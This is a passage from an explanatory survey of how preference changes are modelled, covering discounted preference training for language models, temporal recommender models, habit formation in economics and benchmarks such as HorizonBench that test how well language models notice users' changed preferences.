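Faster forgetting reduces the lag but makes the estimate noisier. A value slightly below 0.95 gives the smallest total error here, but the best value depends on how fast her taste is drifting, which the observer doesn't know. Forgetting also continues at the same rate when her taste is stable, which makes the estimate less accurate because there is no lag to reduce.

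### Dated preferences for language models

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, which they may collect over months or years. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply exponential forgetting to this data. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, and add a date to the reward:

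P(a preferred to b | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t))

Here x is the user's request, a and b are the two answers, r is the reward at time t, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. The training loss, which the method tries to make as small as possible, is

Loss = −Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ, T) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ, T))

where T is the present, tᵢ is the date of comparison i, and aᵢ is the answer the person preferred. Only the reward at time T appears in the loss. The method therefore doesn't reconstruct what people used to want, but treats an old comparison as weak evidence about what they want now.

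Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, needs no separate reward model because it expresses the reward through the language model itself, as τ · log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)). Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x, π_ref(a | x) is the same probability before this training, and τ is a constant. Substituting this expression into the loss above gives non-stationary DPO, which differs from ordinary DPO only in the weight on each comparison.

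Son and colleagues allow preferences to change in any way, provided the total movement of the reward parameters over the whole record is at most a known bound B. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the reward lost through imperfect training shrinks roughly in proportion to √B · n^(−1/4) as the number of comparisons n grows. For a given B, halving the loss therefore takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for fixed-preference methods, whose loss shrinks as n^(−1/2). If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows along with n, and the guarantee does not improve with a longer record.

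The proof also gives a recommended value of γ, which depends on B. In a simulation with eight reward parameters, preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the record, changed gradually during the second and stayed fixed during the last. The recommended γ for this simulation is about 0.94. Any value from 0.5 to 0.97 gave over 80 per cent accuracy in predicting which answer was now preferred, so the method doesn't need a precise estimate of the drift. A sliding window of recent comparisons was more sensitive to its length and worked best when it covered exactly the final stable third.

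The researchers then trained Llama 2, an older open language model, on three datasets with artificial drift. One used survey answers about world affairs and moved gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final opinions with over 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend hardly helped. In another dataset, one automated judge supplied the labels up to a certain date and another supplied them afterwards. When the judges disagreed on most pairs and the change was recent, non-stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points. When there was no change, the two methods did equally well.

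These results show that discounting works when old labels contradict new ones, but no person changed their mind in any of the experiments. In the third dataset, where the labels changed from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers also set γ using the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. Their formula gives γ = 0.77 for a change at step 80 of 100, which cuts the weight of everything before the change to less than a hundredth.

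Training usually also penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that this penalty limits how far the model can move but does not fix an out-of-date reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) suggests avoiding retraining by having a model infer the current reward from a few example choices in its prompt. The paper proves that adding how long people took to choose makes it possible to identify the reward, whereas choices between two answers may not be enough on their own. Dates also can't correct a judgement made too early. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people rate an answer on the spot, often before they have followed the advice and seen how it turned out.

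### Tracking with a constant step size

An observer can forget exponentially without storing any old observations. After each new one, it moves its estimate a fixed fraction μ of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + μ · (observation − old estimate)

With a constant step size of μ = 0.05, an observation n steps old has a weight of 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ, so its influence decays at the same rate as with a forgetting factor of γ = 0.95. If μ shrinks as 1/t, the estimate becomes a plain average of all observations and responds less to each new one.

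Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, infers the reward function of agents that are still learning to maximize it, such as a radar tuning its own settings. Each adjustment an agent makes is a noisy indication of which direction increases the reward, but the observer can't choose the settings at which the agent makes it. The algorithm therefore moves a point through the possible settings, following the agents' adjustments with a constant step size and giving more weight to those made near the point. It also adds random noise, so that the point explores all the settings instead of stopping at the best one. The point spends more time where the reward is higher, and the logarithm of the time it spends at each setting gives the reward function, up to an unknown scale and constant.

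To analyse tracking, Krishnamurthy assumes that the reward function jumps at random between a finite number of versions, with a probability per step proportional to a small number η. The algorithm doesn't need η as an input, but the result depends on how η compares with the step size.

| Speed of change | What the algorithm follows |
|---|---|
| Much slower than the step size | In effect, a single fixed reward function |
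| Similar to the step size | The current reward function, including its jumps |
| Much faster than the step size | An average of all the versions, weighted by how common each is |

In the fast case, the algorithm repeats the static model's mistake of inferring a wish for 20 degrees from someone who wanted first 18 and then 22. The results also hold only in the limit as μ and η approach zero, so they don't show how many observations are enough. In one example with a fixed reward function and only two parameters, the algorithm took 100,000 steps. If the reward jumps before the point has explored the whole space, the observer may be tracking the current reward without having seen enough to describe it.

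A constant step size also implies a particular assumption about drift. *Dynamic Matrix Factorization* models a user's taste as a hidden quantity that changes between observations, and estimates it with a Kalman filter, the continuous counterpart of the switching filter. If the woman's preferred temperature changes each evening by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, the filter's step size settles at about 0.05. An observer that forgets at γ = 0.95 therefore acts as if her taste drifts at about that rate. Because each change is as likely to be up as down, the observer's best forecast for next year is the temperature she prefers today.

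### Separating taste from mood in film ratings

Recommender systems have to follow the drifting tastes of many people at once, often with little data on each. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied over 100 million dated film ratings by about half a million Netflix customers. He predicted user u's rating of film i on day t as

rating = m + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

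Here m is the average of all ratings, and b_i and b_u are how far the film's ratings and the user's ratings tend to be above or below that average. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe gives 0.3 less, the prediction before considering Joe's taste is 3.9. The list q_i describes the film by factors such as comedy or action, and p_u describes how much the user likes each factor. The full model also uses information about which films the user chose to rate.

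The user's liking for each factor k has three parts:

p_uk(t) = p_uk + α_uk · dev_u(t) + p_uk,t

The first part is the user's stable taste. The second is drift in one direction, equal to her personal rate α times dev_u(t), which is the number of days from her average rating date raised to the power 0.4, with a negative sign for earlier dates. Ten times as many days therefore gives only about 2.5 times as much drift. The last part is a separate correction for each day.

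Koren first left out personal taste and measured how much the other changes mattered, using root mean square error in stars on ratings made later than the training ratings.

| What the model allows to change | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.980 |
| How well people rate each film | 0.977 |
| Also a gradual drift in each user's generosity | 0.973 |
| Also each user's generosity from day to day | 0.961 |
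| Also how strongly each user responds to a film's general reputation | 0.956 |

The day-to-day correction made by far the largest difference. A user's ratings on a given day tend to cluster around a single value, perhaps because of her mood or because someone else in the household is using the account. An observer that ignored this could easily mistake one day's generous ratings for a change of taste. When the model included taste and let everything change, its error was 0.880, compared with 0.891 for the fixed version. That comparison doesn't isolate drift in taste, because generosity and reputation could also change.

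Exponential forgetting made the predictions worse. Koren tried many rates, and accuracy improved as he slowed the forgetting and was best with none at all. People's tastes changed over the years, but much of the old taste survived, and old ratings also helped identify similar films. Son and colleagues found the opposite with data in which most of the old labels could be wrong and new labels were plentiful. Netflix users each gave few ratings, and most of their old ones were still informative.

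His alternative was to let a rating's influence on predictions fade while still using it to learn which films are similar. In a second model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films, a rating counts for less the further it is in time from the one being predicted. But when the model learns which films are similar, it gives equal importance to predicting every rating in the record. If someone loved two films in the same week five years ago, that is still good evidence that the films are alike, even if she would enjoy neither now. Letting the influence of ratings fade in this way reduced the model's error from 0.900 to 0.889.

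Koren's model predicts later ratings better because it separates lasting tastes from passing moods, but it cannot predict that a fan of thrillers is about to tire of them. Koren did not try to forecast such changes in taste, which he considered too difficult with so little data on each person.

### Rules for how experience changes taste

To predict a change in preferences, a model needs some account of its causes. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into update rules. A list π represents the user's preferences, and a list v represents the features of the item she has just seen. Her rating of the item is π · v plus noise. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how fast her preferences change.

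Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment the paper cites, each extra viewing of a product shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rule moves the user's preferences part of the way towards whatever she sees:

π_new = π + c · (v − π)

Suppose she rates sport at −0.5, sports items have a value of 1, and c is 0.1. Four items are enough to make her indifferent, and ten raise her rating to 0.48.

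Operant conditioning makes people repeat what turned out better than expected and avoid what turned out worse. The surprise s is arctan(latest rating − expected rating), where the expected rating is an average of earlier ratings that gives recent ones more weight. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, but its explanation requires this order.) The rule is

π_new = π + c · |s| · (sign(s) · v − π)

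so a pleasant surprise moves her towards the item and a disappointment moves her away from it.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of enjoyment to return to its usual level. Students who stuck a sticker of their choice on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it, out of 100, three days later. With b as her baseline preferences, the rule is

π_new = π + c · (b − π)

If the woman who now rates sport at 0.48 has a baseline of −0.5 and sees no more sport, her rating falls to −0.16 after ten more steps at c = 0.1.

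Curmei and colleagues simulated users whose preferences follow each rule, with a recommender that always chooses the item it predicts they will like most. Under mere exposure, the user's taste settles on one item, which the recommender repeats. Under operant conditioning, her taste rises and falls. Good items raise her expectations, so an ordinary one disappoints her, and she loses interest until her expectations fall far enough for something to please her again. The researchers found no sign of such cycles in the psychological literature, which could mean that their formula is wrong. Under hedonic adaptation, her preferences return to their baseline whatever the system recommends.

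The three rules therefore make different predictions that real data could test, but the researchers did not test them on real users or claim that they would fit well. The rules also leave out some obvious distinctions, such as the one between seeing an item and choosing it.

The mere-exposure rule has the same form as the constant-step update, with the user's taste in place of the observer's estimate. Curmei and colleagues identify an earlier music model that used the formula only as a moving average of what people had listened to. The equation can therefore describe songs revealing a listener's taste or changing it. Both interpretations give the same predictions as long as the listener chooses her own music, but only the causal one predicts that a month of jazz chosen by someone else will make her like jazz.

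### Habit or a lasting difference between people

Economists face the same problem when they study habit formation, in which doing something now makes a person more inclined to do it later. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, but this doesn't by itself show that working is habit-forming. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, explains why with urns of red and black balls. Each year a woman draws a ball from her own urn, works if it is red, and puts it back.

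| The urns | What happens after a draw | Why past work predicts future work |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Different from the start | Nothing | It shows what kind of urn she has |
| The same at first | A red ball adds more red balls | Working makes her more likely to work again |
| The same at first | Someone swaps some balls at random, whatever she drew | It shows what was in her urn, but this information goes out of date |

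The third row is habit. Heckman calls this true state dependence, a term that also covers other lasting effects of work, such as higher wages. The last row is drift unrelated to her own choices, and exponential forgetting suits this kind of change.

Suppose that half of the women work in 75 per cent of years, the other half work in 25 per cent, and working in one year has no effect on whether they work in the next. Among those who worked last year, 62.5 per cent work this year, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who did not. A model that treats the women as identical would estimate that a year of work raises the chance of working the next year by 25 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

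The remedy is to follow each person over time and give her a starting level of her own:

P(works in year t) = φ_i + δ · (number of earlier years worked)

The personal level φ_i accounts for stable differences between people, so with a long enough record, δ measures the effect of past work. Heckman used a more general model and found that earlier employment still mattered a good deal for married women past their childbearing years, but the effect was weak for younger women. Methods that did not properly allow for differences between people greatly exaggerated the effect. He also found that the unmeasured differences faded with time, as in the last row of the table, so a fixed personal level was too simple.

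Later work shows how much the answer depends on such assumptions. According to *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, most economists thought lasting differences between women were very important until a 1999 study by Hyslop allowed unexplained influences to carry over from one year to the next. The differences then appeared much less important.

Some forms of habit produce exactly the same patterns as stable differences between people, however long the record. Suppose every urn starts with three balls of each colour, a year of work adds two red balls, and a year without work adds two black. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a suitable mixture of unchanging urns would give every possible work history the same probability as these changing urns do. Researchers could still tell the two apart by offering jobs to women chosen at random and seeing whether they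 worked more in later years than the others did.

A temporary jobs programme has lasting benefits if unemployment itself makes people more likely to be unemployed later, but its benefits end with the programme if people merely differ in how prone they are to unemployment. Similarly, a month of recommending vegetarian meals would change someone's later orders only if what they eat is partly habit.

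### Asking how priorities change

A system that can ask a person questions can use them to set up a situation that might change the person's priorities. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who normally lets others merge but becomes competitive after someone cuts in. A system that used ordinary questions, which ask her to choose between two short clips of driving, would treat her change of attitude as noise.

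They ask their questions in chains. The driver first watches a clip that sets the scene, in which another car might cut in front of hers. She then chooses between two continuations of the scene, and then between two continuations of the one she chose. What happens in one clip can therefore affect her next choice.

The model gives the driver a small number of moods, each with its own reward weights. Within a mood, her choices are Boltzmann-rational. The probability that she moves from mood i to mood j is

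P(next mood = j) ∝ G_ij · exp(u_j · f(ξ))

where f(ξ) lists the features of the clip she has just seen, such as speed and distance to other cars, and the weights u_j show how strongly each feature pushes her towards mood j. G_ij is the designer's assumption about which moves are likely in general. The researchers used two moods and made every move equally likely in advance, so in practice her next mood depended only on the latest clip. The system updates its belief about all the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the chain of questions that should rule out the most possibilities.

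With simulated drivers, the method recovered both sets of reward weights and the rule for changing mood, though the rule took longest to learn. Choosing questions actively, rather than at random, sped up learning for one of the two moods. But in a study with ten people, the two moods the system inferred for each person were nearly identical, with average reward differing by only 6 to 12 per cent. People liked the driving styles the system had learnt for them, but which of the two they preferred didn't clearly depend on what they had just seen. Basu and colleagues suggest that safe, legal driving leaves little room for variety and that a simulator may not make anyone angry. The study therefore shows that the system can learn people's preferences, but not yet that it can learn what causes them to change.

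Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, also let priorities depend on circumstances. In their example, someone waiting in a queue cares about fairness at first, but is tempted to push in as hunger grows and time runs out. Their system infers how much weight to give each priority from a short window of recent experience, and recovers better from sudden changes than systems with fixed weights. However, the system sets its own priorities rather than inferring those of a person it observes. It favours weights under which its recent results score well, and its training discourages it from giving weight to things it can't currently achieve. Using the same rule to infer a person's priorities would tend to suggest that she wants whatever she is already getting.

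### A user who stops ordering meat

An invented example shows what an account of causes can add. A woman orders dinner through an app every evening and has long chosen meat four times out of five. One day she stops ordering meat. An observer that discounts past choices by a factor of γ = 0.95 per dinner estimates her chance of ordering meat as 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ after n dinners without it. The estimate is still 62 per cent after five dinners, drops below 50 per cent after ten, and is about 10 per cent after forty.

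Now suppose she is keeping a forty-day religious fast. An observer with this information can predict that she will order no meat from the first evening and return to her old pattern on the forty-first. The forgetting observer can't predict her return, and once she is back to ordering meat four times out of five, its estimate takes about 17 dinners to rise above a half. It has also lost most of its information about which meat dishes she liked, because by then her orders from before the fast have at most 13 per cent of their original weight.

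But she may instead have become a vegetarian who will order meat only 1 per cent of the time. The table compares three forecasts for the forty-first evening. Each forecast's penalty is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to what she does, so lower is better.

| Observer | Forecast chance of meat | Penalty if she was fasting | Penalty if she is now vegetarian |
|---|---|---|---|
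| Forgets at γ = 0.95 | 10.3% | 1.84 | 0.13 |
| Assumes a fast | 80% | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Assumes a vegetarian | 1% | 3.69 | 0.06 |

The forgetting observer comes second in both cases. A causal model does best if it assumes the right cause and worst if it assumes the wrong one. Her forty dinners don't reveal the cause, because she would eat no meat at any of them whether she was fasting or had converted.

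Identifying the right cause may still not be enough to predict how she will behave after the fast. If her taste returns to a baseline, as in hedonic adaptation, she will go back to her old habits. If eating meat is partly a habit, forty days without it may have weakened her desire for it. And if the app has responded to the fast by showing her only vegetarian dishes, she should come to like them more through the mere-exposure effect, so the app may help make a temporary change last.

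An observer predicts better if it considers both causes. If it thinks a fast and a conversion equally likely, it forecasts a 40 per cent chance that she will order meat on the forty-first evening. If she does, the probability of a fast rises to 99 per cent, and if she doesn't, it falls to 17 per cent. The observer could also distinguish the two causes weeks earlier by asking her, or by noticing that she stopped eating meat on the first day of Lent. A language model might find the reason in something she wrote.

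Both causes may be wrong. She may have stopped because meat became too expensive, and would then start again when the price fell, on a date that neither model predicts. The forgetting model is therefore worth keeping as a third possibility, because it can track a change whose cause is not listed, though with a delay.

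## How well language models track a user's changing preferences

If a woman stops ordering meat, her orders won't show whether she is fasting or has become a vegetarian, but she may have told a chatbot the reason. People now talk to the same assistant for months and often mention events that change their preferences, but they rarely say how their preferences have changed. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks, but never tells the assistant about this new preference. If she then asks whether being respected matters more than being liked, an assistant that relies on her stated preference will reply with more questions instead of the direct framework she now wants.

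An assistant may forget a preference that a user stated, or it may remember the preference but fail to detect that it is out of date. A bigger memory could fix the first problem but might make the second worse, so a good test has to distinguish between them.

### Choosing the preferences before writing the conversations

There is no record of the day a real user's preference changed, so Li and colleagues built their benchmark, HorizonBench, from simulated users. Their program first sets what each user wants at each point over six months, then has a language model write conversations to match. The November 2026 version has 360 users, each with about 160 conversations that together are as long as a 400-page book.

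Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate the researchers based on their survey of real people. When a change happens, the program picks two to five related preferences, and a language model invents an event that would explain a new value for each. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new values. Only some users reveal their new preferences in later conversations.

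In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she starts to prefer step-by-step plans. Soon after, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model must choose between five replies: a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, quick tips and general sympathy. All five suit the situation, including the story she would once have preferred, but only the plan fits her current preference.

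The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, of which 59 per cent concern a preference that has changed. Li and colleagues use two measures of failure to update:

- The old-value rate is the share of wrong answers that match the user's old preference. There are four wrong answers to each question, so errors spread evenly would give 25 per cent.
- The gap is how much less accurate a model is on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

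### Why some models score below chance

The best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

| Model | All questions | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 38.4% | 45.3% | 6.9 |
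| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% | 3.2 |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 2.7 |

The low scores result from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. A model can sometimes pick the right reply without knowing the user, because that reply is the best written or most sensible. To remove such questions, the researchers gave each candidate question to five language models without the full history, and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Five models guessing at random would all be wrong on 33 per cent of questions (0.8⁵). Only 9.4 per cent of the 45,006 candidates passed, which suggests that models could often pick the right reply without knowing the user.

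In the remaining questions, a wrong reply tends to look better than the right one. A model that makes little use of the history will tend to choose the same wrong replies as the five filter models, and can easily score below chance. GPT-5's score of 13.5 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it has less information about a user than a random guesser. When the researchers required only three of the five models to get a question wrong, average accuracy was 38.9 per cent. The two measures of failure to update are more informative than raw accuracy because they compare a model's answers with its other answers to similarly filtered questions.

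### How much of the difficulty comes from change

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points. They got 72 per cent of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their errors on this benchmark have a cause other than preference change.

The old-value rate averaged 29.2 per cent and was above 25 per cent for every model, but it depended heavily on which language model wrote the questions. It was 38.2 per cent on questions written by OpenAI's o3, and 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which together make up about three quarters of the benchmark. The two lower rates are almost exactly what evenly spread errors would give. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences was similar for all three question writers, at 2.5 to 2.9 points, so it is the steadier evidence.

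An even spread of wrong answers may also be the wrong baseline. The filter favours questions with a tempting wrong reply, and models will tend to pick that reply whether or not it matches the old preference. A better baseline would be how often the same models pick the old preference without seeing the history. With the looser filter, 54.3 per cent of wrong answers matched the old preference, so the strict filter may be hiding much of this failure.

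Forgetting over long conversations does not explain the gap. Li and colleagues also wrote shorter histories, in which the question came within two weeks of the last mention of the preference. Models did slightly better on unchanged preferences, as expected if they had less to search through, but the gap widened to 5.7 points.

### Telling the model that the preference has changed

The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations in the history that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event and any that expressed the new preference. This cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 5,300. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user states her new preference.

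| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model improved with the short version, which suggests that finding the right conversations was not their main problem. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, so both models could use the change when it was stated but had been failing to infer it.

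The researchers tested whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. A sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, which may be chance. Describing the change without naming the new value raised accuracy by 16.9 points for GPT-6 Astra and 6.7 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The result is therefore solid for GPT-6 Astra but less certain for Gemini 4 Argon, whose accuracy was only about 6 points higher with the sentence about the change than with the one about the inbox.

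These two models' errors also reflect outdated preferences more clearly than those of the 25 older models. With the full history, the old preference accounts for 41 per cent of the wrong answers from GPT-6 Astra and 53 per cent of those from Gemini 4 Argon, the more accurate of the two.

GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated her new preference. It can usually identify which preference a reply fits, since it picked the intended value for 82 per cent of replies when shown them one at a time. Perhaps it detected her new preference but selected a reply it rated as better for her. The filter makes that habit lower the model's score, and HorizonBench counts the result as an error whatever the reason.

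Some questions may also lack a clear answer, because an event such as a restaurant fire doesn't necessarily lead someone to prefer plans to stories. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the user's old preference and the conversation about the event, then asked which of the five values now described the user. At least two people chose the intended value on 87 per cent of the questions, and all three did on 70 per cent. On those 42 unanimous questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76 per cent with the full history and GPT-6 Astra 33 per cent. Unclear questions may therefore explain some of the errors, but not most of GPT-6 Astra's.

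The leading models have changed since the main tests, which covered 25 models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have answered only the 200 sample questions, and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon remain untested. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent on the sample, well above the 51.3 per cent that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on all the changed preferences, so a newer model could probably beat the previous best of 52.8 per cent.

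### Why searching the history does not help

To save effort, many assistants search past conversations and give the model only the passages related to the user's latest message. Li and colleagues tried four versions of this, each supplying ten passages. One matched keywords, two matched meanings and one took the most recent passages. All four lowered the accuracy of all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences, for example, fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40.3 and 42.8 per cent.

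The keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, compared with the 22.1 per cent expected from drawing passages at random. A request for encouragement before a debate has little in common with a conversation about a fire, so a search for similar passages is unlikely to return the conversation about the fire. It is more likely to return earlier requests for encouragement, which may show the old preference. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to manage outdated memories, also points out that a memory can be out of date and still be highly relevant to the question.

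Writing notes in advance avoids this problem in principle, because the assistant can record a change when it happens. Li and colleagues tested Mem0, a system that builds up memories as conversations arrive. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9 per cent with Mem0's memories and 19.3 per cent with the full history, but it did so poorly with the full history that it is a weak test of any memory system. They also had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon write up to 400 words of notes on the relevant conversations, and told them to record any preference that had changed and why. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5 per cent when answering from the notes and 27.0 per cent when reading the conversations themselves, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0 and 58.0 per cent. If a model doesn't infer the change when it writes the notes, it leaves out both the change and details that might have revealed it later.

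### Recognizing a change and acting on it

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations with 100 simulated users whose preferences stay fixed. Performance fell as the conversations grew longer and the users expressed themselves less directly, so models have trouble retaining and inferring preferences even when nothing changes. Models also did much better on multiple-choice questions than on true-or-false versions of them, probably because a model can guess which option is the odd one out. HorizonBench's filter is a response to the same weakness in multiple-choice questions.

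*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences emerge and become more detailed over time. Memory systems that link related conversations did better than a plain search of the raw text, but they still had trouble as time passed and when a request drew on several areas of the user's life. In this test, later evidence mostly adds to the user's earlier statements, whereas in HorizonBench it can overturn them.

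*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the test that best separates remembering from updating. It has 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. The researchers then ask the model three separate questions. One asks directly whether he still cycles to work. Another assumes that he does, by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan since he rides every day. The last simply requests a commuting plan for the week.

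In half the scenarios, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, it has a knock-on effect, as with the broken leg. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the same-fact scenarios first and the knock-on scenarios second.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request |
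|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92 per cent of the same-fact changes when asked directly but used the new information in only 71 per cent of practical requests, so it failed to apply some changes it could recognize. The low scores for false assumptions are harder to interpret. If a man who broke his leg some months ago asks for a maintenance plan because he rides every day, his leg has most likely healed. His request is the newest evidence, so a model may be right to accept it.

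STALE also mixes changed preferences with changed circumstances. The man with the broken leg may still love cycling, in which case only his options have changed. Such changes should be easier to infer than those in HorizonBench, because a broken leg rules out cycling, while a promotion only makes a preference for direct answers more likely.

### Memories with a status

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, the memory system in the last row of the table. When a new remark arrives, the system looks for older memories that the remark might affect, including ones on other topics, and labels each one current, out of date, replaced or uncertain. The answering model may then rely only on the current ones. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2 per cent, although the model remained weak on practical requests.

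Ordinary memory systems do not settle whether a new remark replaces an old memory. LightMem, the best of the five systems that Chao and colleagues tested, retrieved the new evidence for 78 per cent of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in more than half of those cases. LightMem often found the old memory that a new remark contradicted, but it marked only 3.3 per cent of these memories for an update. It kept the rest alongside the new versions, with nothing to show which was current.

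CUPMEM succeeded on STALE and note-taking failed on HorizonBench, but both the methods and the tests differ. CUPMEM checks each new remark against specific old memories, while the note-takers wrote one general summary. CUPMEM's designers also created STALE, and the changes in it follow more directly from what the user said. Running CUPMEM on HorizonBench would show how well it handles changes that are only probable.

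*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal version of this kind of memory as a belief about the user's present preferences. The assistant would update that belief with the same calculation that a switching filter uses to track a walker between two doors, but from remarks and purchases instead of footsteps.

Nobody can carry out this calculation over everything a person might want, so HabitusMem has a language model write the belief in words. Each line records a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. An order for oat milk might apply to only one delivery, and a gift for a friend is weak evidence of the user's own taste. HabitusMem outperformed the other memory systems compared on two benchmarks, one for answering questions and one for tasks such as ordering deliveries. However, its training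 examples came from other language models, and the researchers checked their format but not their accuracy. The system also has no explicit switch probability, so nobody can inspect or adjust the rate of change it assumes.

Keeping replaced memories instead of deleting them also helps when an old preference returns. If the woman who gave up meat was fasting for Lent, an assistant that labelled her favourite meat dishes as out of date can suggest them again at Easter.

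### Passing moods

A user's messages can also change from day to day because of her mood or the topic, while her lasting preferences stay the same. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each post from a different forum, and had a language model score the posts on 26 traits, values and attitudes. About 74 per cent of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, and the other 26 per cent was between people.

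The 74 per cent figure includes measurement error, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out, although it is often read as the influence of the situation alone. The error could be very large, because the researchers scored every post by two methods and the two sets of scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. Harry and colleagues attribute the low correlation to differences in calibration, but using a different scale would not lower a correlation.

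They also acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates the estimated differences between people. If the scores were pure noise, the average of a person's three posts would have a third of the variance of a single post. Without a correction, the estimated share of variance between people would then be (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25 per cent, close to the reported 26. The scores contain some real information, since posts in a forum about suicide showed more signs of anxiety and distress. But the study can't show how much of what people write reflects a passing state.

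The same researchers described different kinds of user, such as someone distressed and someone driven, to GPT-4o and two smaller language models, and found that the descriptions hardly changed the replies. Newer models may adapt better. An assistant also needs to avoid the opposite mistake of treating a temporary mood as a new preference, such as assuming after one anxious evening that a user will keep wanting reassurance.

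### Predicting real individuals

Simulated users have preferences that a computer can look up. To test how well language models predict real people, researchers build digital twins, language models given extensive information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the largest test so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Press coverage of the paper in September 2026 included Gupta's *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026).

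Peng and colleagues built digital twins of 1,784 people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic choices. They ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes, such as whether the person would share a particular news story. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average difference between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

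| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
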